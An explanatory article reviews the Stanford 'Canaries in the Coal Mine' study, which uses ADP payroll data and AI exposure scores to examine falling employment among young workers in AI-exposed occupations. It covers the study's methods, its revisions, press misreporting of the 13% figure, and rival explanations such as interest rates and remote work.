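# The Stanford "Canaries in the Coal Mine" study of AI and young workers' employment

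## The question in 2025 and the data used to answer it

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* is a working paper by three Stanford researchers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It examines American employment since the spread of generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text and code on request. Using the payroll records of millions of people, the researchers reported in August 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. They said the pattern was consistent with an effect of AI on entry-level work, but cautioned that other causes might have contributed.

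### The dispute in mid-2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the summer of 2025, 46% of American adults used a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) at work, according to a survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Meanwhile, young graduates were struggling to find jobs, and the Wall Street Journal wrote of an "employment crisis" among them. Technology executives offered AI as an explanation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The head of Amazon said that AI would replace jobs at his company.

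Theory could not settle whether AI would reduce employment, because a tool that lets one programmer do the work of two may halve the number of programmers or, if cheaper software brings in enough new customers, raise it. Some commentators took rising unemployment among graduates as a sign that AI was already displacing them. Others replied that the trend had begun long before the technology spread. Evidence from job advertisements was also mixed. The jobs site TrueUp showed technology postings recovering, while the data firm Revelio Labs found postings falling fastest at entry level. Figures from Indeed showed fewer openings for new graduates, including in occupations with little exposure to AI.

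Academic findings were also mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found minimal effects on earnings and hours in Danish administrative records. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment rose in the American industries and states more exposed to AI. Before the Stanford paper, Chandar had compared more and less exposed occupations and found little difference overall. He used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee used the same survey with other exposure scores and found declines.

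The Current Population Survey samples too few people to answer this question well. It covers about 60,000 households a month, which is enough to estimate the national unemployment rate but leaves few people in any one age group and occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted between 26 and 53 software developers aged 22 to 25 in each month's sample, and between 2 and 14 home health aides of that age. If a sample contained 40 young developers and their employment then fell by a fifth, a later sample would contain about 32. But chance alone moves a count of 40 up or down by about six (roughly the square root of 40), so a single month's figure could hardly distinguish a real fall of that size from random variation. The survey's estimates for these small groups often changed by 20% or more from one month to the next. The American Community Survey is larger and has less of this problem, but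 its results for 2024 were not due until October 2025.

### The payroll records

ADP is the largest payroll processor in the United States and handles pay for firms that employ more than 25 million people. The Stanford researchers used its records to build a sample with between 250,000 and 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in every month. The Current Population Survey, by comparison, reached at most 51,000 employed people of all ages a month.

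"Canaries in the Coal Mine" discards much of ADP's data, keeping only full-time workers aged 18 to 70 at firms with earnings records for every month from January 2021 to July 2025. The condition on firms prevents changes in ADP's client base from distorting the figures. Without it, a large company that switched to ADP in 2023 would look like a burst of hiring. But the condition also excludes firms that opened or closed during the period.

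ADP had job titles for about 70% of workers, and the Stanford researchers excluded the rest from the 2025 paper. ADP's research team had already used job descriptions, industry and location to help sort the titles, more than 7,000 after standardisation, into the federal government's Standard Occupational Classification. The Stanford researchers used these occupation codes to attach an AI exposure score to each worker's occupation. After all the exclusions, between 3.5 and 5 million workers remained in each month.

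A sample of that size reduces random error but not selection bias, and ADP's clients were not chosen at random. The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), released a year later, gives the fullest account of how the sample differs from the wider economy. The sample leaned towards larger firms and included very few employers with fewer than ten people. Manufacturing and wholesale trade were overrepresented, while retail, hotel and restaurant work was underrepresented. The share of workers in highly exposed occupations was also larger than in the government's household surveys. The missing job titles look less worrying, at least for comparisons between age groups, because the share of workers without a title followed similar trends at all ages, though it varied more between industries.

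Restricting the sample to continuously present firms substantially changes its measured employment growth. In the revision's sample, total employment grew 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, while national nonfarm payrolls grew 3.1%. When the researchers let firms enter and leave, employment in the ADP data shrank by 3.7%. They suggest that firms that survive for years tend to grow faster than average. The sample also loses track of young people who move to firms outside it, even though they are still employed. A fall in employment in these records is therefore a fall at a particular set of established firms, and may not match the national figure.

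ADP provided the data for the study. It also supports the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the researchers did the study, as a member of the lab's corporate affiliate programme and through a sponsored project unrelated to the paper. According to the funding note in the 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, ADP may check the paper before release to make sure it reveals nothing confidential, which is narrower than a veto over findings. The payroll records are proprietary, so outside economists cannot simply rerun the analysis, although the lab now publishes results by occupation.

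ADP also promoted the work. On 26 August 2025, the date on the paper, its research arm, ADP Research, published *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data*. That title presents AI as a cause, whereas the Stanford researchers had written only that their findings were consistent with AI having an effect. A year earlier, ADP Research had found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years before.

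### How an occupation gets an exposure score

Payroll records show who has a job and at what salary, but not what AI could do in that job. For that, the researchers used a score from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues at OpenAI, the research organisation OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.

The score starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into written task descriptions, about 19,000 in all. Each task gets one of three labels:

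- **E1, direct exposure:** a person with access to a large language model through something like ChatGPT could do the task in half the time or less, with no loss of quality.
- **E2, exposure through software:** the model alone would not save that much time, but additional software built on top of it could.
- **E0, no exposure:** neither would halve the time at the same quality.

The worked examples that Eloundou and colleagues gave their annotators illustrate these boundaries. Repairing faulty equipment is E0 because most of the task is manual. Negotiating a contract is E2 because a model could help resolve the two sides' differences, but many people would first have to adopt new tools. A task can count as exposed even if it still requires a person. Prescribing allergy medication, for example, is also E2, although a doctor must still make the final decision.

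Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 each labelled the tasks, choosing from three labels. The Stanford paper uses GPT-4's labels. These matched the human labels about 66% of the time, and the two sets agreed more closely when averaged by occupation.

To turn labels into a number for an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues calculate

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2,

where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of the occupation's tasks with each label. The half weight allows for the extra investment that the additional software would require. They also publish a lower bound that counts only E1 and an upper bound that counts E2 in full, but β is the version the Stanford researchers chose. Tasks that O\*NET marks as core to an occupation generally count twice as much as supplemental ones.

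Take an invented occupation, a membership officer at a museum, with six core tasks and four supplemental ones.

| Task | Weight | Label | Label value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write renewal letters | 2 | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Summarise written feedback from members | 2 | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Translate notices into Spanish | 2 | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer queries from members' account records | 2 | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
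| Compile a monthly report from the database | 2 | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Check members' cards at the door | 2 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proofread the newsletter | 1 | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit photographs for the newsletter | 1 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set out chairs for events | 1 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry parcels to the post room | 1 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | | | **9.5** |

The score is 9.5 divided by 16, or about 0.59. With equal weights for all ten tasks, it would be 0.55. Either figure puts the museum job in the top quarter of occupations, which starts at 0.50 when scores are based on GPT-4's labels. A score of 0.59 does not mean that AI could replace 59% of membership officers, or even do 59% of their work unaided.

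The Stanford researchers ranked occupations by β and divided them into exposure quintiles, from 1 (least exposed) to 5 (most exposed). Health aides fall in quintile 1, stock clerks in quintile 2, and marketing and sales managers in quintile 4. The researchers use software developers and customer service representatives as their standard examples of highly exposed occupations.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their score. The 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the annotators knew language models better than they knew most of the occupations they were judging. Some results look odd, such as a fairly high score for barbers, because the method accounts for a task's importance to the job only by classing it as core or supplemental. The score also reflects a 2023 judgement of what was technically feasible, and it is not meant to show whether the time saved would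 help workers or displace them.

### Automation and augmentation in Claude conversations

To draw that last distinction, the Stanford researchers used a second source, the Anthropic Economic Index, which records how people use AI. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had Claude classify one million conversations from one week in December 2024. The paper comes from Anthropic, and its authors include the company's chief executive, Amodei, who had predicted that AI would displace young workers. Part of the evidence on that prediction therefore comes from his own company.

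Claude first classified whether a conversation might involve an occupational task, then matched it to the closest O\*NET task. Separately, it chose the pattern that best described how the person was working with Claude. Two patterns count as automation. In *directive* use, the person hands over a whole task with little further interaction, such as asking Claude to format a document. In a *feedback loop*, the person mainly reports results to Claude, typically by pasting in one error message after another until the code runs.

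The other three count as augmentation. In *task iteration*, the person and Claude refine a piece of work together. In *learning*, the person wants an explanation, and in *validation*, the person asks Claude to check work already done. Claude classified 43% of the conversations as automation and 57% as augmentation. Human reviewers of 150 classifications thought Claude had picked the best label in about 91% of them.

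For each occupation, the Stanford researchers took the share of related conversations in each category, then ranked occupations separately by automation and by augmentation. An occupation can rank low on both because Claude was instructed to answer "None" liberally when the pattern was unclear.

The labels describe the form of a conversation, which may not match its economic effect. A programmer who spends an afternoon pasting in error messages counts as automation, even though the programmer is still working. If a shopkeeper asks Claude to explain a tax rule instead of calling an accountant, that counts as augmentation, even though the accountant has lost business. Handa and colleagues could not see what people did with the answers, and they point out that someone may heavily rewrite a "directive" answer outside the chat window. They also could not tell whether users worked in the relevant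 occupation, since a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone on a diet. Their sample left out Anthropic's business customers, whose use of AI presumably affects hiring most directly.

Neither the exposure score nor the Anthropic index shows whether a particular employer uses AI or hired fewer people as a result. The payroll records don't show this either, because ADP anonymises its client firms and the researchers cannot match them to outside data on which firms have adopted AI. Every worker in an occupation gets the same score regardless of age, so the researchers can compare age groups within the same kind of work, but the score doesn't capture any differences between the tasks of junior and senior workers.

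Exposed occupations also differ from other occupations in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Under GPT-4's labels, the average exposure score (β) is 0.06 for occupations that need little or no preparation and 0.51 for those that usually require a bachelor's degree. Comparing exposure quintiles therefore largely means comparing graduate office work with manual work, and anything else that hurt young graduates after 2022 could produce a gap between the quintiles.

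## What the August 2025 paper found

In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented their results as six facts:

1. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI.
2. Total employment was still growing, but employment of young workers had stagnated.
3. Young workers' employment had fallen in occupations where people use AI for automation, but not in those where they use it most for augmentation.
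4. Young workers in exposed occupations had still lost ground when the researchers compared exposure quintiles inside the same firm.
5. Employment had changed more than pay.
6. Most alternative versions of the sample gave similar results.

All six findings are patterns in ADP's records, and none directly measures an effect of AI. The researchers cautioned that the first two could reflect other changes in the economy, and they used the later ones to test some of those other explanations.

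### Employment by occupation and age

In their simplest analysis, the researchers compared headcounts for each occupation and age group through July 2025 with those in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. The number of young customer service representatives followed a similar path. In both occupations, employment of older workers kept growing.

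The researchers added four examples from lower down the exposure ranking:

| Occupation | Exposure quintile | Employment at ages 22 to 25 after October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and sales managers | 4 | Fell, but less than for developers |
| First-line production supervisors | 3 | Grew, but less than for workers over 35 |
| Stock clerks and order fillers | 2 | No obvious difference from older workers |
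| Health aides | 1 | Grew faster than for older workers |

To check whether the pattern held beyond a few chosen occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many occupations had gained young workers since October 2022 in their November 2025 revision. By September 2025, close to 70% of occupations in quintile 1 had gained young workers, compared with less than half in quintile 5, though there were many exceptions in both groups.

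When the researchers pooled the most exposed occupations, quintiles 4 and 5, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 6% between October 2022 and July 2025, while employment of 35- to 49-year-olds grew by more than 9%. In quintiles 1 to 3, employment grew by between 6% and 13% in every age group, and the young did about as well as everyone else. A slump that mainly hit young graduates could produce this combination, but one that hit all young workers equally, or all ages equally in exposed occupations, would not.

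Young workers' total employment stagnated because growth in the lower three quintiles roughly offset the decline in quintiles 4 and 5. According to a later count by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, quintiles 4 and 5 held about 57% of the sample's young workers in November 2022. A 6% fall in those two quintiles lowers the age group's employment by about 3.4 percentage points, while growth of 6% to 13% among the other 43% adds back between 2.6 and 5.6 points.

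The 6% is a fall in the number of young people employed in the exposed group. The relative decline is larger because employment in the comparison group grew. If young workers' employment in quintiles 1 to 3 rose by 6%, the bottom of the reported range, the relative decline was 11% (0.94 divided by 1.06 is 0.89). If it rose by 13%, the relative decline was 17%. Either way, at least half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs.

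### The comparison inside firms

These headcounts mix different employers. Suppose that higher interest rates hurt software companies and banks more than hospitals. Young people in exposed occupations would then lose jobs because of where they worked, even if AI had changed nothing. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposure quintiles within each firm, month by month, using a Poisson regression. In compact form, and leaving out the error term, their equation 4.1 is

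log(E[y(f,q,t)]) = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t).

Here y is the number of workers in one age group that firm f employs in quintile q in month t, and E[y] is its expected value. The researchers ran the regression separately for each age group. They chose a Poisson model because some firms have no young workers in a given quintile in some months, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The firm-by-quintile term, α, removes lasting differences in staffing, such as a hospital employing more aides than programmers. The firm-by-month term, β (unrelated to the exposure score of the same name), removes anything that changes a firm's employment by the same proportion in every quintile, such as a lost contract or a company-wide hiring freeze. The remaining term, γ, is the change in a quintile's employment since October 2022 relative to quintile 1.

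Two invented firms show how this works. The table gives their numbers of workers aged 22 to 25.

| Firm and quintile | October 2022 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking firm, quintile 1 | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Shrinking firm, quintile 5 | 200 | 142 | −29% |
| Growing firm, quintile 1 | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Growing firm, quintile 5 | 200 | 213 | +6.5% |

If employment of young workers had changed at the same rate in quintile 5 as in quintile 1, the shrinking firm would have 160 young workers in exposed jobs and the growing firm would have 240. Both have about 11% fewer than that, which gives the same γ for quintile 5, about −0.12. But the growing firm has added young workers in exposed jobs, so a negative firm-controlled estimate does not by itself show that employment fell.

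The two firm terms do not rule out several other explanations. The firm-by-month term removes only the part of a shock that all quintiles share. If a company responds to higher interest rates by cutting office recruits and keeping its warehouse staff, γ includes the difference. The same is true if firms hired too many people in exposed occupations after the pandemic and then cut back, a possibility the researchers raised themselves. The firm-by-quintile term removes only constant differences, so any pre-trend would remain.

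The regression also covers only some of the firms in the sample. A firm had to employ at least 10 workers of the relevant age in every month and have at least 100 worker-months in each quintile over the whole period, an average of about two workers per quintile. This excludes small employers and specialised ones, such as a software company that has no young cleaners or labourers and so has nobody in quintile 1 to compare its developers with. The researchers wrote in 2025 that their results were not sensitive to these restrictions, though the firm-controlled estimate weakened in the 2026 revision.

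### From 12 log points to 13%

In the paper's regression, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 12 log points in the most AI-exposed occupations relative to the least exposed by July 2025. Estimates for older groups were much smaller and generally not statistically significant.

In 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave the original paper's unrounded estimates as 11.7 log points for quintile 5 and 10.5 for quintile 4. Both had a p-value of 0.02, meaning estimates this far from zero would occur about one time in fifty if there were no real difference. For quintile 5, this implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 log points. The data therefore pointed to a decline, but its size was very uncertain.

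The 2025 paper reports 12 log points in one place and 13% in others without showing the conversion. The calculation that follows is not the researchers' own. A difference in logarithms becomes a ratio through the exponential function, and the percentage depends on which group is the base:

- e^(−0.12) = 0.887, so the exposed group is 11.3% below the least exposed group.
- e^(0.12) = 1.127, so the least exposed group is 12.7% above the exposed group.

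The printed 13% matches the second figure, but readers would normally take a "13 percent relative decline" to mean that the exposed group ended up 13% lower. The correct number for that meaning is 11%. The match with 13% also depends on rounding to 12 log points first, because the unrounded 11.7 log points give 11.0% and 12.4%.

In the November 2025 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the data to September 2025, kept the same regression and conditions on firms, and again found a relative decline, this time of 15 log points, which they reported as 16%.

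| Version | Estimate | Exposed group below the least exposed | Least exposed group above the exposed | Printed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 12 log points | 11.3% | 12.7% | 13% |
| November 2025 | 15 log points | 13.9% | 16.2% | 16% |

The discrepancy is about two percentage points and doesn't change the direction of the result. It matters mainly when comparing the headline figure with estimates from other studies.

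The headline figure rose from 13% to 16%, but the fall in young workers' employment in the two most AI-exposed quintiles of occupations stayed at 6%. The increase reflects a wider gap within the firms included in the regression, not job losses among another 3% of young workers in exposed occupations.

### Automation and augmentation

To compare automation with augmentation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues regrouped occupations using the Claude data. Ranking them by total Claude use gave results close to those from the exposure score. When they ranked them by automation, they also found that young workers' employment fell in the highest group, which included accountants, receptionists and software developers.

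When the researchers ranked occupations by augmentation instead, changes in young workers' employment followed no clear order, and the highest quintile had some of the fastest growth. They concluded that the results were consistent with the idea that automation substitutes for workers and augmentation does not.

A footnote in the paper weakens that contrast. In the two lowest augmentation quintiles, the average occupation accounted for 0.01% and 0.09% of Claude conversations, compared with between 0.33% and 0.47% in the other three. A low augmentation score often meant that people hardly used Claude for the job, as with cooks and welders, so a comparison of the top and bottom quintiles reflects both how much people used Claude and how they used it.

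The top of the ranking also mixed chief executives and registered nurses with general maintenance and repair workers, who have some of the lowest exposure scores. Employment growth among young maintenance workers would count as growth in an "augmented" occupation, although AI probably has little to do with it.

The automation ranking has a related problem. Claude use rose along with automation, from 0.05% of conversations for the average occupation in the lowest group to 0.73% in the highest, so the apparent effect of automation could be an effect of heavier use. The researchers got similar results when they repeated both rankings without the occupations that had little or no Claude use, but they did not separate the three measures statistically in 2025.

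In the August 2026 revision, which calls augmentation "complementary usage", Brynjolfsson and colleagues put automation, augmentation and overall use into one regression, so that each estimate holds the other two measures constant. The outcome was the percentage change in an occupation's employment from November 2022 to June 2026. The table shows the difference in growth, in percentage points, associated with a score one standard deviation higher on each measure. Asterisks mark statistical significance at the 5% level.

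| Age | Automation | Augmentation | Overall use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −2.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −3.7* |

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation, while augmentation was not significantly associated with growth. The automation estimate shrank steadily with age. Among workers aged 41 to 49, augmentation was associated with a gain of 2.4 points.

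This is better evidence than the separate rankings, because heavier use of Claude alone cannot explain the automation result. The result also held with later releases of the index, which added use through Anthropic's programming interface, the tool businesses use to build Claude into their own software. With those releases, the automation estimate for the youngest group was −8.4 points, and the augmentation estimate for workers aged 41 to 49 was again +2.4. The simple ranking by augmentation gave mixed results with the newer data.

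The researchers called the age pattern their most direct evidence on mechanism. But the regression contains only the three measures of Claude use, so it does not control for education or anything else that distinguishes accountants and receptionists from nurses. If the occupations with the most automation were losing young workers for some other reason, the loss would still appear in the regression as an effect of automation.

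Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggested why young workers might be more vulnerable. Language models learn from text, so they may be best at replacing what the researchers call codified knowledge, the kind students learn from books. Tacit knowledge, which people pick up through experience, may be harder to replace, and older workers have more of it. In November the researchers added that not hiring juniors may be the easiest way for a firm to cut back, since it does not have to dismiss anyone. The age pattern fits these ideas, but the researchers did not test them directly in either 2025 version.

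### Checks on the sample

Conditions specific to the technology industry were the most obvious alternative explanation. Many technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and slowed down in 2022 and 2023. A change in American tax law that took effect in 2022 also required companies to spread deductions for software development costs over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad, instead of deducting the full cost at once. Either development could have reduced the hiring of young programmers even without AI.

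Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without computer occupations, and separately without firms in the information sector, and found similar patterns both times. But official statistics classify many firms that write software for clients under computer systems design rather than the information sector. In November 2025 they excluded those firms as well, again with similar results.

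Both 2025 versions presented these checks as charts. In 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues added numbers, using the occupation-level estimate, which has no firm controls and so is not directly comparable with the 13%. They measured how much less young workers' employment grew in quintile 5 than in quintile 1 between November 2022 and June 2026:

| Sample | Quintile 5 relative to quintile 1, ages 22 to 25 |
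|---|---|
| All occupations and firms | −19.3 percentage points |
| Without computer occupations | −19.0 points |
| Without technology firms | −16.6 points |

Excluding technology firms shrinks the gap slightly, and excluding computer occupations barely changes it. Neither exclusion removes everyone the technology industry's slowdown could have affected, since the first leaves in programmers at banks and the second leaves in recruiters at software companies. Even so, the estimates change so little that the slowdown is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The checks do not rule out causes that affected young office workers across the economy, such as the spread of remote work.

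The researchers also let firms enter and leave the sample. The pattern was similar in both the 2025 paper and the 2026 revision, which suggests it does not depend on following a fixed set of employers. But if young people in exposed occupations increasingly joined start-ups that ADP does not serve, even the wider sample would show a decline in their employment. The researchers acknowledge this possibility in the 2026 revision and note that new business applications have been well above their pre-pandemic level.

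Adding part-time and temporary workers also made little difference in either year, though it would have narrowed the gap if many young people had moved from full-time to part-time jobs at the same firms. Results for men and women were similar in 2025. In the 2026 data, the average decline was steeper for young women, who were more likely than young men to work in highly exposed occupations.

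## Press coverage and rival explanations, August 2025 to mid-2026

### How the press reported the 13%

Journalists covered the Stanford paper widely, and some left out the word "relative" or the researchers' caution about causes. In the Fortune article *First-of-its-kind Stanford study*, Lichtenberg (2025) kept the phrase "13% relative decline" and mentioned the firm controls. He also wrote that the analysis "rules out" interest rates and pandemic disruption, but the firm controls could not rule these out.

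In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that young workers in highly exposed jobs had "experienced a 13 percent decline in employment", omitting that the decline was relative. The number of young workers in the two most exposed quintiles had fallen 6%. Two of the researchers were more careful in interviews with Thompson. Chandar called the 13% a relative decline, and Brynjolfsson said, "This is not a causal test, to be clear." But Chandar, like some journalists, overstated what the firm controls could do when he said that economy-wide shocks such as interest-rate changes were not driving the within-firm result.

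The Wall Street Journal named AI as the cause in its headline, which the blog The Dangerous Economist reprinted in *There Is Now Clearer Evidence AI Is Wrecking Young Americans’ Job Prospects* (2025). Later in the article, reporter Justin Lahart pointed out that ChatGPT had arrived while the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. The technology site Neowin ran the headline *Study: AI wiping out entry-level jobs for young workers*, then quoted the researchers' much weaker phrase, "consistent with the hypothesis". In May 2026 Amherst College's careers office, the Loeb Center, described a "13% employment drop between 2022 and 2026" in *AI is having ‘a significant and disproportionate’ effect* (2026), although the 13% covered only the period to July 2025.

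A California state senator's website hosts draft slides by Chandar (2026), *AI and Labor Market Trends*, which describe the study's findings as "Correlations, not causal". A California Senate paper cited a Stanford study of national employment data, probably this one, as evidence that entry-level roles were suffering.

### The occupation-level estimate

In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations with a simpler comparison than the one behind the 13%. For each age group, they calculated the percentage change in each occupation's employment between November 2022 and June 2026, then compared average growth across the exposure quintiles, giving larger occupations more weight. This occupation-level estimate has no firm controls. Among workers aged 22 to 25, growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in quintile 5 than in quintile 1 (95% confidence interval roughly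 11 to 25 points). Quintile 4 was 14.5 points behind quintile 1, while quintiles 2 and 3 hardly differed from quintile 1. In the older age groups, quintile 5 was never more than 5 points behind, and none of those differences was statistically significant.

Like the 13%, the 17.9 points are a gap between two groups, not a fall in employment. The estimate covers firms with continuous ADP records since January 2018, which lets the researchers look at trends before ChatGPT. The gap was 19.3 points among firms present since January 2021, the sample used for the technology-sector check.

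The researchers tested a rival explanation by adding a measure of it to the regression, so that they were comparing occupations with similar values on that measure. If the rival explanation were right, the gap should shrink, provided the measure captured the rival cause well.

### Interest rates and timing

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argued that the downturn began too early and moved too fast for AI to be the main cause. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer. They examined more than 238 million American job advertisements from the data firm Lightcast, using the same exposure score as the Stanford researchers. Advertisements for the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

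Employment can keep falling long after hiring slows, because people continue to leave and employers do not replace them all. On this view, the decline after November 2022 was a delayed result of the hiring slowdown that spring. By June 2023, nearly half of the fall among young software developers and customer service workers had already happened. For AI to have caused that early decline, companies would have had to redesign work around an unreliable new chatbot within about six months. ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with security assurances for companies, came out only in August 2023. In the last quarter of that year, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

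Iscenko and Curto Millet also explained how a general hiring freeze could look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest group, but no 22-year-olds replace them. Employment at ages 22 to 25 falls by a quarter, while older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. If hiring slowed most in AI-exposed occupations, employment would fall most among young workers in those occupations, whatever caused the slowdown.

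Advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had also fallen roughly in parallel, which suggests a general cut in hiring. But that result depends on the definition of a junior role. Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's classification, which is inferred from job titles and descriptions. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) also used Lightcast data, from four countries, but counted advertisements that asked for no more than three years' experience. They found that the share of these advertisements had fallen more in occupations with greater AI exposure.

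Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which used estimates from a paper by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in different occupations responds to interest rates. AI-exposed occupations were on average less sensitive to rates than other occupations. Construction, for example, responds strongly to interest rates but has little AI exposure. When the researchers divided occupations into a more and a less rate-sensitive half, young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both. Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited the same paper as evidence that monetary policy hits easily automated work especially hard.

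The August 2026 revision added the interest-rate measure to the occupation-level regression, and the gap barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Among firms present since 2021, it shrank from 19.3 to 17.4 points. But the measure is a weak control. Zens and colleagues estimated sensitivity from monetary policy shocks before 2020, which worked mainly through goods-producing industries. The 2022 increases may have affected software companies and banks in ways these estimates do not capture. The estimates are also less detailed by occupation than the AI exposure score, and they do not separate young workers from old.

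Better evidence against the interest-rate explanation comes from later years, when rates stabilised and then fell but the gap continued to widen through June 2026. A rate shock can have lasting effects on hiring, but it does not readily explain why young workers in exposed jobs were still falling further behind more than three years later.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly conceded the argument about timing. With firm controls, the relative decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they wrote that earlier declines were probably due at least partly to other factors. A start in 2024 would have given employers more than a year to adopt AI, which weakens the objection about speed, but it also makes the drop in young software developers' employment during 2023 poor evidence of an AI effect. The 2024 date depends on the firm-controlled estimate, which proved sensitive to changes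 in the data when the researchers revised the paper.

### Trends before ChatGPT

In August 2025 the Stanford researchers wrote that AI exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models came into wide use, even during the pandemic. If exposed occupations had already been following a different trend, the employment gap after 2022 might have been a continuation of it.

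Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found signs of such a path. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. In the most exposed groups, the risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. The change tracked the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate. Once they accounted for that rate, AI exposure after the launch explained almost nothing more. However, the steepest increases in the funds rate in their data came just before and during the spread of AI, which limits a regression's ability to separate the two effects.

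Unemployment claims are also a poor guide to entry-level hiring. They cover people who have lost a job and qualify for benefits, and many new graduates do not qualify. If firms stop recruiting juniors but dismiss nobody, employment of 22-year-olds can fall without a rise in claims. Unemployment risk was unusually low at the early-2022 starting point, and by the later years it was comparable to its level before the pandemic.

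Frank and colleagues studied graduates directly, using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took fewer of the most AI-exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. Recent classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a weak market for graduates rather than a problem confined to AI-exposed work. The researchers did not settle on a cause, but listed higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, tax changes and remote work as possibilities.

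A year after the first version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged earlier trends in their own data. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed from 2018–2019 to mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. It had returned to its old relative level by November 2022 and later fell 17 points below it. The researchers argue that a simple reversal of the pandemic boom should have stopped at the old level.

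That is a reasonable argument against a temporary boom as the whole explanation, but the same figures show little sign of a change in pace when ChatGPT arrived. The loss was 13 points over the 29 months before November 2022, or about 5.4 points a year, and 17 points over the following 43 months, or about 4.7 points a year. Frank and colleagues also point out that the Stanford gap is a widening trend, with no sudden drop in November 2022. A technology that employers adopted gradually would not necessarily cause a sudden drop, so the trend is compatible with an AI effect in the later years, but the launch date does not help to identify one.

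### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler proposed that remote work was the main cause of weak junior hiring, a theory that The Irish Times (2026) called "persuasive". New recruits need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder when people work from home, so employers might come to prefer experienced workers. Remote work also spread through largely the same occupations that later scored high on AI exposure. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between remote work and AI exposure was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and janitors near the bottom.

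Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025, mostly from online résumés. They measured how the junior share of new hires changed in occupations with different exposure to AI and remote work. When they analyzed the two kinds of exposure separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either one went with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share by 2025. Carpenters and financial analysts differ in remote-work exposure by roughly two standard deviations, so about one in 20 new analyst jobs had switched from a junior to a senior hire, relative to carpentry.

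When they put both measures into one regression, the remote-work estimate stayed about the same, but the AI estimate shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI estimate in a regression that leaves out remote work could therefore include the effects of remote work.

This comparison may favour the remote-work explanation, because the remote-work measure comes from what employers offered in job advertisements, while the AI score is a judgement of what the technology could do. When two causes overlap, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulations and concluded that the AI score would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. They also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than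 other firms with a similar mix of occupations. They had no comparable data on which firms had adopted AI.

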